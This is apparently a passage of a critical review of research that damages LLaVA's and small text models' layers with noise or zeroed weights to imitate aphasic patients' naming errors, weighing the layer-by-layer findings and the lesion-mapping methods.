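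Non-words also seem to be the most common error at every depth. Yang and colleagues write that they made up 50–81% of errors at each of the 40 layers. This range can't include missing answers, because non-words are only 35% of all errors in the totals above. Without missing answers, the share is 64%, which fits the range. If this reading is right, at least half of the wrong answers LLaVA produced at every layer were non-words. Depth changed the proportions, but no group of layers produced mainly errors of meaning. This fits a gradient, or differences in severity, better than a module for meaning with clear boundaries.

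Formal errors, such as "mat" for "cat", were rare at every layer. They reached about 8.4% of responses at the most susceptible layer and averaged 3.5% across layers. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum of 3%, probably for a broader average. In patients whose errors are mainly formal, they make up about 38% of responses. Even the model's low figures are too high, because they include names and words that did not meet the test's rule for similar sound. When the researchers excluded these, formal errors made up 1.3% of all responses, or 1.1% without answers that were just the beginning of the target word. The usual explanation for their rarity is that LLaVA has no index of words by sound.

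The paper gives two accounts of how errors change as the damage grows. In the first, non-words appear at moderate strength and missing answers dominate at the highest. In the second, severity is σ multiplied by the share of units affected, and missing answers peak at intermediate severity before giving way to non-words. The first account rests partly on settings with half the units affected, where severity cannot exceed 1.0 and so never reaches 1.21, the point at which non-words overtake correct answers. But the paper also applies the first account to the full range of settings, where the two accounts disagree about the heaviest damage.

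In a pilot comparison with 81 patients, the researchers also tested two ways of setting weights to zero, which they call ablation and zero perturbation. Noise reproduced the complete error pattern of 36.5% of the patients, compared with 26.5% for ablation and 6.7% for zero perturbation. The large gap between the last two is puzzling, because the researchers describe both as silencing the chosen units completely. They do not report errors by depth for either method, so it is unclear whether silencing units would produce semantic errors in the same layers as noise.

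### Matching individual patients

Yang and colleagues also looked for a damaged model to match each of the 278 patients. A category matched if the model's count and the patient's differed by no more than two standard deviations, the limit set for ordinary variation between two sittings of the test. For 97.8% of the patients, some damaged model matched in at least six of the seven categories, and for 79.5% one matched in all seven.

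These percentages are less impressive than they seem, partly because each patient could be paired with the best of 200,000 damaged models. When the researchers used the median over the 50 seeds instead of the best seed, the share of patients with at least six matches fell from 97.8% to 55.8%. The tolerance was also wide, at about 23 answers for neologisms. The average patient produced 14, so a model that produced none would match the average patient in that category.

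The researchers checked whether the model's error types occur together in realistic combinations. They drew five damaged models at random for each patient and found at least six matches for 34.9% of patients. With artificial profiles, which kept the spread of each category but broke the links between categories, the figure was 25.8%. This suggests the combinations carry some information, though the advantage disappeared at the looser standard of five matches.

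Different lesions could match the same patient. One patient's errors were reproduced by light damage to layer 10 and by heavier damage to layer 34. In the six cases the paper lists, the two lesions that matched best under different selection rules were 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 24 layers apart. The depth of the damage therefore limits the error pattern but does not determine it. Similarly, the later attempt to identify the damaged layer from the errors could only narrow it to a range of nearby layers.

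The choice of units within a layer also made little difference. The researchers repeated the experiment, adding noise to the units that responded most selectively during naming. On a subset of 20 seeds, the share of patients with at least six matches was 58.3%, against 59.4% for randomly chosen units. If a small group of units in each layer were responsible for naming, noise in that group should have had a clearly different effect. But the comparison covers only the overall match with patients, so it could miss differences in individual errors.

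### A different result for the early layers

Five months earlier, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) reported different results for the same model in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. Their method, the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM), adds the same kind of noise to one layer at a time and then compares the model's errors with the brain damage of stroke patients. They found that semantic errors peaked with damage to layers 8–20 and that layers 1–5 were relatively robust.

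Their numbering starts at 1, so these are layers 7–19 and 0–4 in the main experiment's numbering. The ranges for semantic errors, 7–19 and 17–29, overlap only at layers 17–19. The two studies' findings for the first layers are nearly opposite. Nine of the ten researchers on the July paper also worked on the February one, but the July paper does not mention the disagreement.

Which of the two results is right matters for making models smaller. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that if damage to early layers has little effect, developers might remove those layers or store them less precisely. If the July figures are right, early layers would be a poor choice for this.

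*Replicating Aphasic Picture Naming in Large Language Models*, a poster from the same group (Desai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agrees with the July paper on the first layers. In the poster, damage to layers 1–9 led to missing answers, and semantic errors emerged at layers 17–29. Errors within a category, such as "dog" for "cat", were more common near the middle, and errors by association were more common higher up. Neologisms appeared at layers 9–21 in the poster but at layers 28–39 in the July paper. Part of this difference could be due to how they were counted, since the poster kept neologisms separate from non-words that resemble the target and the July paper merged the two. The agreement on early layers is not independent confirmation, because both results come from the same group's work with the same model.

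The designs of the February and July studies differ in several ways.

| | Yang and colleagues | Fridriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength σ | 1.1 to 2.0 | 0 to 1.9 |
| Share of units affected | 10–100% | 10–90% |
| Random seeds per setting | 50 | repeats not reported |
| Pictures the intact model misnames | excluded | exclusion not reported |
| Sorting of errors | trained classifier | fixed rules |
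| Extreme settings | kept | removed before the comparison with patients |
| Basis of the results by depth | half the units affected | range of settings not stated |

The noise range for the February study comes from its supplement, because the main text gives only part of it. The supplement describes the range for a sentence-completion task, and the paper gives no separate range for picture naming.

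If the range was the same for naming, 11 of the 20 noise values were below the July minimum. One of them, σ = 0, does no damage. At σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the affected weights change sign.

Weak noise could explain why semantic errors peaked closer to the input in the February results. Layers near the input break down under less damage than layers near the output. Strong noise in the early layers therefore soon leaves the model giving no answer, and semantic errors appear mainly when the noise is in later layers. With weaker noise, damage to the early layers would lead the model to make semantic errors, such as saying "corn" for peas, at more of the noise settings. Including weak settings in the average should then move the peak for these errors towards the input.

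It is much harder to explain the robust first layers in this way. Suppose that weak noise had no effect at all on layer 0, so that accuracy was 100% at the 11 weak values, and that accuracy at the 9 stronger values was the July average of 20.2%. The overall average would be

(11 × 100% + 9 × 20.2%) / 20 = 64%

Layer 39 averaged 71.9% under strong noise. For its overall average to fall below 64%, its accuracy under weak noise would have to be below 58%, so weak noise would have to do more harm than strong noise. The requirement is less extreme for a middle layer. If a middle layer averaged 50% under strong noise, its accuracy under weak noise would have to fall below 76% while layer 0 was almost unaffected. That could happen only if the middle layer were more sensitive than layer 0 to weak noise and less sensitive to strong noise. Neither study reports such a crossover, though the February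 noise range could have revealed one.

Before comparing the model with patients, Fridriksson and colleagues discarded settings that produced almost no errors, more than 95% missing answers, or errors almost entirely in one category. The supplement lists 7,200 settings for sentence completion, of which 2,228 remained. If the results by depth also leave out the discarded settings, early layers could look less fragile than they are.

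For example, suppose that at an early layer, 60 of 100 settings stop the model from answering, 20 leave it half right and 20 leave it almost perfect. Its average accuracy is about 30%. At a late layer, 10 settings stop it from answering, 30 leave it half right and 60 leave it almost perfect, for an average of about 75%. The filter keeps only the settings that leave the model half right, so both layers then average 50%. If the remaining settings happened to be milder at the early layer, that layer would even look sturdier. The paper does not specify whether its figure for the layers uses all settings or only those that passed the filter.

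**Sorting the answers.** Fixed-rule programs are bad at recognising a failure to respond when the model produces a description or comment instead of a name. Yang and colleagues tested two such programs on LLaVA's answers, and neither recognised any of the failures to respond. They classified 60–66% of these as unrelated words and 14–21% as semantic errors. Fridriksson and colleagues' fixed-rule program agreed with human raters on more than 97% of responses, but it is unclear from the paper how many of those responses came from a damaged model.

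If the program used for the February results made the same mistake, it would have counted some missing answers as semantic or unrelated errors. At moderate damage, those two types are the most common errors in the February results, while non-words are prominent in the July paper. This misclassification could therefore explain part of the difference in semantic errors. It can't explain why the early layers seemed robust, because even the weaker programs identified correct answers almost perfectly.

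The July study damaged both the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer. The February supplement first says that noise was added to the attention weights, then that it could be added to any weights in the layer. If the naming experiment damaged only attention, the feed-forward part of the first layers was undamaged, and the results would show only that attention in those layers appears robust to noise.

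The remaining differences matter less. Including pictures that the intact model misnames would add a similar number of errors at every layer. Not repeating the runs with different seeds would make the results noisier, but the July results varied little between seeds, so chance is unlikely to have reversed the trend across five layers.

The noise range and the way answers were sorted therefore plausibly explain the shift in the semantic peak. The conflict over the first layers is unresolved, and the most likely explanations are the filter and the choice of weights. The July result deserves more trust for now, because its settings are better documented and its accuracy figures do not depend on a filter. Testing all 40 layers with the same weights and classifier, and with σ from 0 to 2.0, would probably settle the matter.

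### From model errors to stroke lesions

Fridriksson and colleagues mainly wanted to use stroke patients as an outside check on language models. Neurologists have long studied which brain injuries go with which errors. The researchers argue that if a damaged model makes errors like those of a patient with an injury in a certain place, the comparison may show something about how the model works.

The method begins with the patients, 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. For each of 24 regions in the left half of the brain, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the extent of the damage from the patient's errors:

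damage in region r = a_r + Σ_k b_rk · e_k

Here e_k is the share of responses in category k, such as semantic errors, and a_r and b_rk are estimated from the patients' data. In patients left out of the fitting, the regression explained at most 26% of the variation in damage for picture naming and 21% for sentence completion, and less in most regions.

Next, the researchers used the same equations to predict a brain lesion from each damaged model's errors. They found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, averaged those patients' real lesions and correlated this average with the predicted lesion. For comparison, they did the same with 2,000 random groups of five patients.

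The similar patients gave a higher correlation than the random ones in 1,333 of 1,987 settings for picture naming (67.1%) and in 1,522 of 2,228 for sentence completion (68.3%). The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The median gain for naming was 0.073, so a minority of settings with clearly worse correlations must have pulled the average down. The paper reports extremely small p-values, but the settings are not independent, because neighbouring settings often produce nearly the same errors and so match the same patients.

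A more basic problem with the comparison is that both lesion estimates come from the same patients. The regression estimates the typical lesion of a patient with a given set of errors, and so does the average lesion of the five most similar patients. The two should agree better than chance for almost any set of errors within the patients' range, whatever its source. A useful control, which the paper does not report, would be to put error profiles invented without a language model through the same procedure. If these also beat the random groups in about two thirds of cases, the result would reflect the patients and the regression, with no special contribution from the model.

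Fridriksson and colleagues also connect the type of error to two pathways in the brain. The ventral stream, which runs through the lower temporal lobe, is associated with meaning, and the dorsal stream, higher up, with the sounds of speech. For each task, they compared the 200 settings that leaned most towards semantic errors with the 200 that leaned most towards phonemic errors, a category that combines formal errors with non-words close to the target. The predicted lesions for the semantic group lay more in the ventral stream than those for the phonemic group.

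The equations show where this result comes from. The researchers measured the ventral lean as the average predicted damage in ventral regions minus the average in dorsal regions. Since each prediction is a weighted sum of the error shares, the difference is one too:

ventral lean = c_0 + Σ_k c_k · e_k

Each c_k is the average of b_rk over the ventral regions minus its average over the dorsal regions, so it depends only on the patient data. In the patients, semantic errors were associated with ventral damage and phonemic errors with dorsal damage, so c should be higher for semantic errors than for phonemic ones.

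Suppose the values were 0.06 for semantic errors and −0.05 for phonemic ones (both invented). If the first group of settings averages 30% semantic and 5% phonemic errors, the second group has the reverse, and nothing else differs, the gap in ventral lean is 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0275. The only facts about LLaVA used here are the error percentages that defined the groups. Differences in the other categories could weaken or reverse the gap, but it is the result to expect from these equations.

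The equations also don't include the number of the damaged layer. If noise in layer 10 and noise in layer 34 produce the same errors, the equations predict the same lesion for both. The link between semantic errors and the ventral stream is therefore not evidence of which layers handle meaning. Fridriksson and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the model's results may have inherited the division from the patients. They still take the result as a sign that the model's errors have enough structure to be mapped to the brain, but the equations would predict a lesion from any list of percentages.

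Many of the damaged model's error profiles fall within the range seen in patients. The main difference is that the model makes few errors in sound. Fridriksson and one of his co-authors have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to BLUM.

### Phonemic and semantic errors compared directly

*Perturbation-based Regional Interpretability through Subtraction Mapping* (Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested directly at which layers phonemic errors exceed semantic errors, or the reverse, according to a summary in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang and colleagues). Guan's team used the same model and treated each random seed as a separate participant. They compared the two types of error across layers with a method from brain imaging, which gives more weight to a difference that extends over several neighbouring layers than to one at a single layer.

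In a group of deep layers, damage favoured phonemic over semantic errors, and the finding held in data set aside for checking. The opposite pattern, favouring semantic errors, appeared consistently but was not statistically significant. The test therefore showed a single dissociation, because it did not establish a matching region where damage favoured semantic errors.

If Guan's team defined phonemic errors as Fridriksson and colleagues did, the category includes non-words that resemble the target, and the deep cluster may largely reflect the non-words found in the main experiment at layers 28–39. It is also unclear from the summary whether the test compared layers at equal accuracy. Finally, the test treats seeds as participants. Repeating it with fifty seeds shows that a result does not depend on which units received noise, but every run damages the same trained model, so statistical significance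 here does not extend to other models.

Yang and colleagues say the result converges with one of their own from an independent direction. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, they tested whether LLaVA has trouble with the same pictures as 88 patients. For correct answers, the agreement was strongest with damage to layer 22 (rank correlation 0.51). For formal errors and neologisms, it was weak at every depth. The two studies address different questions, but their evidence is not independent in the usual sense, because Guan co-authored both papers and both add noise to the same model.

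That analysis also makes it harder to identify a layer responsible for meaning. Agreement with patients on semantic errors peaked at layer 35, well above layers 17–29, where these errors were most frequent. Agreement peaked at layer 15 for unrelated words and at layer 39 for non-words that resemble the target. Damage to a layer can evidently cause many semantic errors without causing them on the pictures that patients find hard.

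## Whether the damaged layer or the strength of damage decides the error

Damage to LLaVA's early and late layers produced different mixtures of errors at the same noise settings. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that layer and strength influence the error separately. But the same settings do much more harm near the input than near the output. If the amount of harm decides the error, mild damage to an early layer should produce the same mistakes as heavy damage to a late one.

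Two later studies by the same group, on the same model, address this question. One measures harm by how uncertain the damaged model's answer is. The other trains a network to identify, from the model's errors, which layer the noise was added to.

### How undecided the model is

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the damaged model gave to its candidate tokens just before it produced the first one. They summarised the shape of these probabilities with six measures. The most important is spectral flatness, a term from signal processing, which divides the geometric mean of the probabilities by their arithmetic mean:

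SF = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_K)^(1/K) / [(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K) / K]

Here K is the number of tokens included. SF is 1 when all of them are equally likely and approaches 0 when one has nearly all the probability. For example, if four candidates have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.031 and their arithmetic mean is 0.25, so SF is about 0.13. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the geometric mean rises to 0.22 and SF to about 0.89, although the first candidate is still the most likely.

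The paper gives two values for K. The main text says the measures cover the whole vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, but the formulas in the supplement use only the ten most likely. The reported numbers fit ten much better. If a model gave "cat" 90% of the probability and spread the rest evenly over the whole vocabulary, SF would be only about 0.10, whereas the reported average for correct answers is 0.271. With ten tokens, SF compares the top ten candidates with each other and ignores the probability of all other tokens. It also describes only the first token of an answer, so it doesn't cover the later tokens of a non-word split into several, such as "sassd".

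Correct answers had the lowest flatness (0.271), followed by semantic errors (0.385), mixed errors (0.388), unrelated words (0.592), formal errors (0.648), missing answers (0.700), non-words that resemble the target (0.750) and neologisms (0.831).

These figures describe whole models rather than individual errors. According to the supplement's formula, the researchers took all the damaged models in which a given type of response was the most common and averaged the flatness over everything those models produced. The figure for semantic errors therefore includes pictures that the same models named correctly. It measures the overall flatness of models prone to semantic errors, which is already close to a measure of how badly the noise has damaged them.

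### Early, middle and late damage at equal flatness

To test whether the layer affects the type of error when output probabilities are equally flat, Yang and colleagues grouped their results by damage to layers 0–9, 10–20 and 21–39, then plotted how common each type of response was at each level of flatness. In all three groups, correct answers were most common at low flatness, semantic and mixed errors appeared as flatness rose, and neologisms and missing answers were most common at high flatness. The researchers concluded that the layer determines how much the damage changes the output probabilities, and that the resulting shape of those probabilities determines the error.

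This would explain why equal noise has such different effects at different layers. About 55% of LLaVA's answers were missing when the first six layers were damaged, compared with about 5% when the last layer was damaged. On this account, damage to early and late layers causes the same progression of errors, but the same amount of noise advances it further in early layers.

Part of the result would hold whichever layer the noise hit, because the model picks each token from the same probabilities that flatness summarises. A model that reliably names a cat must give "cat" most of the probability, so reliably correct answers will have low flatness. A model that has lost nearly all preference among tokens will pick almost at random from a vocabulary full of word fragments, so its answers will often be non-words.

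In the middle of the range, flatness constrains the type of error less, because it measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, not which tokens receive it. Ten equally likely tokens could be animals such as "dog", "fox" and "rabbit", any of which would be a semantic error, or they could be word fragments. At the same flatness, early damage might have led to one of these outcomes and late damage to the other. The agreement between the three groups is therefore evidence for the severity account, although flatness is a less independent measure of harm than, say, accuracy on a separate task.

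The test compares only the order in which the types of error appear, so it could miss differences in how common each type is. Semantic errors could be five times as common after late damage as after early damage at every level of flatness and still appear before non-words in both groups. A functional gradient combined with a severity effect would produce this pattern. The groups are also very broad. The last one contains 19 layers, including most of the layers where semantic errors were most frequent in the main experiment and all of the layers where non-words were most frequent. Averaging over the group would hide any change between these two bands.

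The single path also fits the main experiment poorly when damage is heavy. Missing answers have a lower average flatness than non-words, so as flatness rises, a model should fall silent before it starts producing non-words. Early damage raises flatness the most, so it should be the first to move the model from silence to non-words. But with half the units affected, early damage led mainly to silence, while non-words were concentrated after damage to layers 28–39, where noise raises flatness the least. The published description of the layer-group test can't settle this conflict because it places non-words and missing answers together at the high end. Heavy damage may well cause different failures at the two ends of the model, whatever happens at milder levels.

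Two further results in the paper add little support to the severity account. In the first, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the type of response from all six measures of shape. It recognised correct answers, neologisms and missing answers, but never predicted the other five types. The shape of the probabilities thus separates mild from severe damage, but not errors like "dog" from errors like "mat". The rarity of the missed types probably contributed, because such classifiers tend to ignore types that make up only a few percent of the data.

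The other result is a correlation of −0.92 between how much two error types differ in shape and how often they occur in the same damaged models. Semantic and mixed errors, for example, had very similar shapes and usually occurred together. A strong correlation is to be expected, because the shape assigned to an error type is an average over the damaged models in which it is common. If two types always rose and fell together, their averages would cover the same models and be alike, even if the researchers had measured something irrelevant.

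A larger doubt arises because the sequence from correct answers through semantic errors to non-words depends partly on the program that runs the damaged model. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a different program on four models with about 7 billion parameters, roughly half LLaVA's 13 billion. In three of the four, 66–71% of all answers were unrelated words. Semantic errors and missing answers almost vanished, at no more than 0.01% and 0.1%. The original LLaVA behaved the same way when they ran it in the new program. Until someone identifies the difference between the two programs, it is risky to treat the sequence as a property of the model's layers.

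### Failing on the same pictures as patients

Two speakers can make the same number of semantic errors on different pictures. Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether LLaVA's errors fell on the pictures that people with aphasia find difficult. They calculated how often patients gave each type of response to each of the 175 pictures, using 1,007 test sessions from 88 patients. They did the same for the damaged model, averaging over all layers and noise settings. They then compared the two rankings of the pictures using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

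LLaVA has something like the first of Dell's two steps, from meaning to word, but not the second, from word to sound. The researchers therefore predicted that its correct answers and its semantic, mixed and unrelated errors would match the patients', but that its formal errors and neologisms would not. They made no firm prediction for missing answers or for non-words that resemble the target.

| Response | Rank correlation with patients | 95% interval |
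|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Unrelated | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Non-word close to target | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Semantic | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Formal | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Neologism | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

As predicted, six of the eight categories correlated with the patients' and the other two did not. But the intervals for semantic and formal errors overlap, so the contrast is not clear-cut. With damage to layer 19 alone, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27, which would be unlikely by chance over 175 pictures, even for the highest of 40 layers. Yang and colleagues argue that rarity can't explain the poor match for formal errors, because they made up 6.3% of responses, compared with 2.7% for semantic errors. But in the main experiment, formal errors were just 2.1% of the damaged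 model's answers, and some of those were names or words that did not sound like the target, so there were too few genuine cases to interpret a weak correlation easily.

The six positive results may also be largely one result, because patients and the model will both make more errors of most types on a picture that is difficult overall. The researchers explain the match for non-words in this way. Words such as "stethoscope" are hard for both, but for different reasons. Patients named the stethoscope correctly 16% of the time and mostly produced non-words when they failed. LLaVA named it correctly 24% of the time, and its most common error was semantic. Across all the pictures, patients and the model had the same most common error only where both mostly gave no answer. Holding each picture's overall difficulty constant would show whether the separate error types also match.

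This study kept pictures that LLaVA has trouble recognising even without noise, so some of the difficulty doesn't come from the damage. These pictures include an iron, a rake and some celery, all of which LLaVA named correctly less than 1% of the time. When the researchers removed the 13 pictures on which patients and model differed most, the correlation for correct answers rose from 0.50 to 0.56. A rise was expected because they chose which pictures to remove by how much patients and model disagreed.

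### What the peak at layer 22 means

The match for correct answers depended on the damaged layer. It was 0.29 for layer 0, fell to about 0.10 for layers 5 and 6, rose to 0.53 for layer 22 and ended at 0.42 for layer 39. Yang and colleagues describe layer 22 as a layer for processing meaning, because probing studies have found information about meaning in the middle and later layers of other models. However, all values from layer 20 to layer 28 were between 0.49 and 0.53, and differences that small are not evidence that layer 22 has a special role.

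The severity of the damage could also explain why the match with patients peaks in the middle layers. The model's ranking of pictures by difficulty can closely match the patients' ranking only if the model finds some pictures clearly easier than others. Damage to early layers makes it fail on most pictures, and damage to the last layers leaves most of them correct. The undamaged model names nearly everything, and its correlation with the patients is only 0.13. Noise in the middle layers more often leaves accuracy in between, where differences between pictures show up best. The paper's supplement similarly notes that the match is best where the damage is neither trivial nor catastrophic. Comparing layers at equal accuracy would show whether layer 22 still differs from the others.

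The paper also gives two inconsistent accounts of the gap between the confidence bands for matching and non-matching categories. In one passage, the gap is positive throughout layers 18–28 and smallest at layer 22, at 0.09. In the next, it is about 0.07 in the early layers and about 0.30 at layer 22. Both accounts use bands computed over 50 random seeds, which all damage the same trained model. Correlations for correct answers vary only from 0.488 to 0.508 across these seeds. Resampling the pictures gave the much wider interval in the table, so the bands understate the uncertainty, and neither account of the gap is reliable.

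Matches with individual patients do not identify a particular layer either. For each patient, the researchers looked for the damaged model whose successes and failures on the pictures were most like the patient's. Meaningless matches would be spread evenly over all settings, with an average layer of 19.5 and an average noise strength of 1.55. The best matches had almost the same averages, 19.7 and 1.54, although the researchers report that they clustered around these values. The standard deviation of the matching layers was 10.3, not far below the 11.5 of an even spread. Only the share of affected units clearly differs from an even spread, averaging 67% instead of 55%.

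The results from the four smaller models do not support a common depth. Their best matches came from damage to layers 4, 13, 19 and 22, at relative depths between 13% and 79%, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27. Each was the best of up to 3,200 settings, and the best of 3,000 unrelated rankings of 175 pictures would reach about 0.27 by chance. The true chance level is lower because neighbouring settings produce similar rankings, but the published significance tests don't correct for choosing the best setting. In these runs, only one or two of the eight categories matched the patients. The original LLaVA did no better in the same software, so the result of six out of eight also depends on the software.

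### Working back from the errors to the damage

*Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* tests whether the damaged layer can be identified from the errors alone, which should be possible if damage to each layer produces distinctive errors. Yang and colleagues damaged LLaVA at 4,840 settings, covering every combination of the 40 layers, 11 shares of affected units (0% to 100%) and 11 noise strengths (1.0 to 2.0). They then trained a neural network on 3,389 of these settings to predict the layer, share and noise strength from LLaVA's answers, and tested it on 726 others.

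The network received 166 numbers for each setting. Seven were the rates of the different response types. The rest described the answers, including their length, their word variety, the probabilities the model gave them and how close they were in meaning to the correct names.

From this information, the network identified the exact layer in 14.8% of cases, about six times the chance level of 2.5%. Its prediction was within five layers of the correct one in 77.6% of cases, compared with 27.5% by chance, so it could usually locate the damage only approximately. It estimated the strength of the damage fairly well, and better than the layer. Its predictions explained 57% of the variation in the share of affected units (R² = 0.57) and 32% of the variation in noise strength.

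The researchers also trained networks on less information, with revealing results.

| Information given to the network | Exact layer | Within five layers | Share of units (R²) | Noise strength (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of the seven response types | 4.9% | 35% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Also text, probabilities and variety of words | 13.7% | 74% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Also closeness in meaning | 14.7% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.33 |

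The rates of the seven response types, such as semantic errors and non-words, were nearly as good as the full set of inputs for estimating the share of affected units, but they were little help in identifying the damaged layer. A network given only these rates can hardly distinguish layer 10 from layer 25. This supports the severity account for the usual clinical categories. But when the network was also given details of the answers themselves, its score for locating the approximate layer doubled. Damage to different layers therefore does affect the answers differently, in ways that the seven categories mostly don't capture.

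Two features of the design could have distorted the layer scores, but neither matters much. In 440 of the 4,840 settings, the share of affected units is 0%, so there is no damaged layer to find and even a perfect method could identify the layer in only about 91% of cases. The researchers also damaged the same units whenever the layer and share were the same, so a network might have learned to recognise particular units from their effects. But networks tested on a complete new set of damaged models, with different random units, still identified the exact layer in 16.3% of cases.

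### Recreating the errors with the wrong layer

The researchers next applied the predicted damage to a fresh copy of LLaVA and compared the resulting errors with the original ones. They counted a reproduction as highly faithful if the two lists of response rates had a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely their proportions agree) above 0.85 and a correlation above 0.90. By this standard, 81.4% of the 4,840 attempts succeeded. The success rate was about the same whether or not the network had identified the exact layer.

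Rare errors have little effect on whether a reproduction meets the standard, because the most common responses dominate both measures. Suppose the original model gave 70% correct answers, 15% missing answers, 10% non-words and 5% semantic errors. A reproduction with 70% correct answers, 10% missing, 18% non-words, 2% unrelated words and no semantic errors would still count as highly faithful, with a similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.98. The 81.4% therefore shows that the network can recreate the overall level of failure, but not that it can recreate the balance between semantic errors and errors of form.

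Most of the wrong predictions were close to the right layer, so the equal success of exact and inexact predictions doesn't show that distant layers are interchangeable. In a more informative control, the researchers kept the predicted strength but chose the layer at random. The rate of faithful reproductions fell from 79.9% in this repeat of the experiment to 62.8%. When they instead kept the predicted layer and used the average strength for every case, the rate fell to 42.4%.

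Yang and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends mainly on the strength of the damage rather than its location, but their comparison is biased towards strength because the settings range from no damage to noise in an entire layer. For the settings with 0–20% of the units affected, the average strength was far too high, and the similarity fell to 0.48. These settings make up more than a quarter of the total, and a third of them involve no damage. With a narrower range of strengths, the layer would have mattered relatively more. The control also shows that location matters, since using a random layer caused 17 in every 100 attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Most reproductions changed little, but a minority went badly wrong, and the average loss was greatest when the original damage was in layers 0–9.

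### A smooth gradient between layers

Yang and colleagues considered whether the network had predicted layers poorly because of how they trained it. The original training penalized the network equally for mistaking layer 22 for layer 21 and for mistaking it for layer 3. They tried a rule that gave partial credit for nearby layers, expecting it to help if the layers' functions changed smoothly with depth. The rule did not raise the rate of exact predictions, and the rate of predictions within five layers of the correct one stayed the same.

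This is weak evidence against a gradient. The original network came within five layers of the true one in 78% of cases, so it must already have learned that neighbouring layers have similar effects, and partial credit may have had nothing to add. The 78% does not establish a gradient either, because most wrong predictions would also land nearby if the model consisted of several modules of about ten similar layers each. The network's mistakes could distinguish the two possibilities, since they should spread to both sides of the true layer throughout the model if there is a gradient, but rarely cross a boundary if there are modules.

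The success rate varied with depth. The network identified layers 0–2 in 36.1% of cases, layers 3–18 in 10.0%, layers 19–35 in 14.4% and layers 36–39 in 19.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that many middle layers do equivalent work, while those near the input and output have more distinctive roles.

Some of this pattern would arise even if all layers were equally distinctive, because layers at the ends have fewer neighbours. A network that always narrowed the answer to the true layer and up to four layers on either side, then picked one at random, would be right 11% of the time in the middle of the model, where it would have nine layers to choose from, and 20% of the time for layer 39, where it would have five. Its average for the last four layers would be 16%, not far below the 19.5% reported. For the first three it would be 17%, less than half the actual rate, so those layers do seem distinctive.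 Layer 22 also stands out at 28%, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the middle layers are interchangeable.

### Redundant layers or uninformative errors

The researchers call the middle layers functionally redundant but acknowledge that their measures may miss differences between them. The networks trained on less information make that second explanation more likely. If damage to the middle layers had identical effects, more detailed descriptions of the answers should not have helped much, yet they made a large difference. One-word answers to simple drawings carry limited information, and longer answers might reveal more about the layer. However, the last group of measures, on closeness in meaning, improved the exact score by only one percentage point, so more measures of the same kind would probably not help much.

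Similar errors from damage to different layers also don't show that the layers are redundant. A part is redundant if others can do its job when it fails. Two fuses wired in series are not redundant, because the lamp goes out whichever one blows. Layers that each perform a different but necessary step could likewise produce the same errors when damaged. Strong noise makes this more likely, because it also disrupts every later layer.

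The group's comparison with patients doesn't settle the matter either. When Yang and colleagues gave the trained network patients' response rates, it assigned those with global or Broca's aphasia, who were severely impaired on average, to layers around 11 and 12. It assigned those with anomic aphasia, a milder form, to layers around 23. The researchers took this as a sign that some information about the layer survives. But patients' test results contain only the response rates and figures derived from them. On damaged models, networks given only this information were off by 12 layers on average, while always guessing layer 20 would be off by only 10. Early damage is also the most harmful in LLaVA, so the network may simply have matched severe impairment with early layers.

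Damaging two middle layers at once would test redundancy more directly. If each layer can compensate for the other, damaging both should do much more harm than the sum of the effects of damaging each alone. Experiments that remove or swap whole layers in text models test whether layers are interchangeable without relying on the kinds of error the models make.

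## Zeroing weights in text-only models

A text-only model can write whole sentences, so damaging it can reveal grammatical errors that don't show up in picture naming. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five such models layer by layer and had another language model check the output for symptoms of aphasia. They reported that damage to early layers mainly disturbed meaning and grammar, while damage to layers somewhat past the middle disturbed word sounds and fluency. Dell's account of speaking, in which meaning comes before form, would predict roughly this order, but the evidence for this order is weaker than the number of outputs suggests.

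### Seven matrices and a random mask

The five models have about 1 billion parameters each and come from three families. Four are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and the fifth is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. Base models are trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models are trained further to answer requests. The Gemma model has 26 layers and the others have 16.

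Each lesion affected one of seven weight matrices within one layer. Four of them belong to the attention part. The query and key matrices determine how much a token draws on each of the others, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. The other three, called gate, up and down, make up the feed-forward part:

feed-forward output = Down · [f(Gate · x) × (Up · x)]

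Here x is the token's vector and f is a fixed function with f(0) = 0. To damage a matrix W, the researchers multiplied it, entry by entry, by a random mask M:

W' = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise

The severity s was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At s = 0.25, about a quarter of the weights became zero and the rest kept their values, so the matrix's output shrank on average to three quarters of its normal size. The noise in the LLaVA experiments was harsher because it also reversed the signs of many weights and enlarged others.

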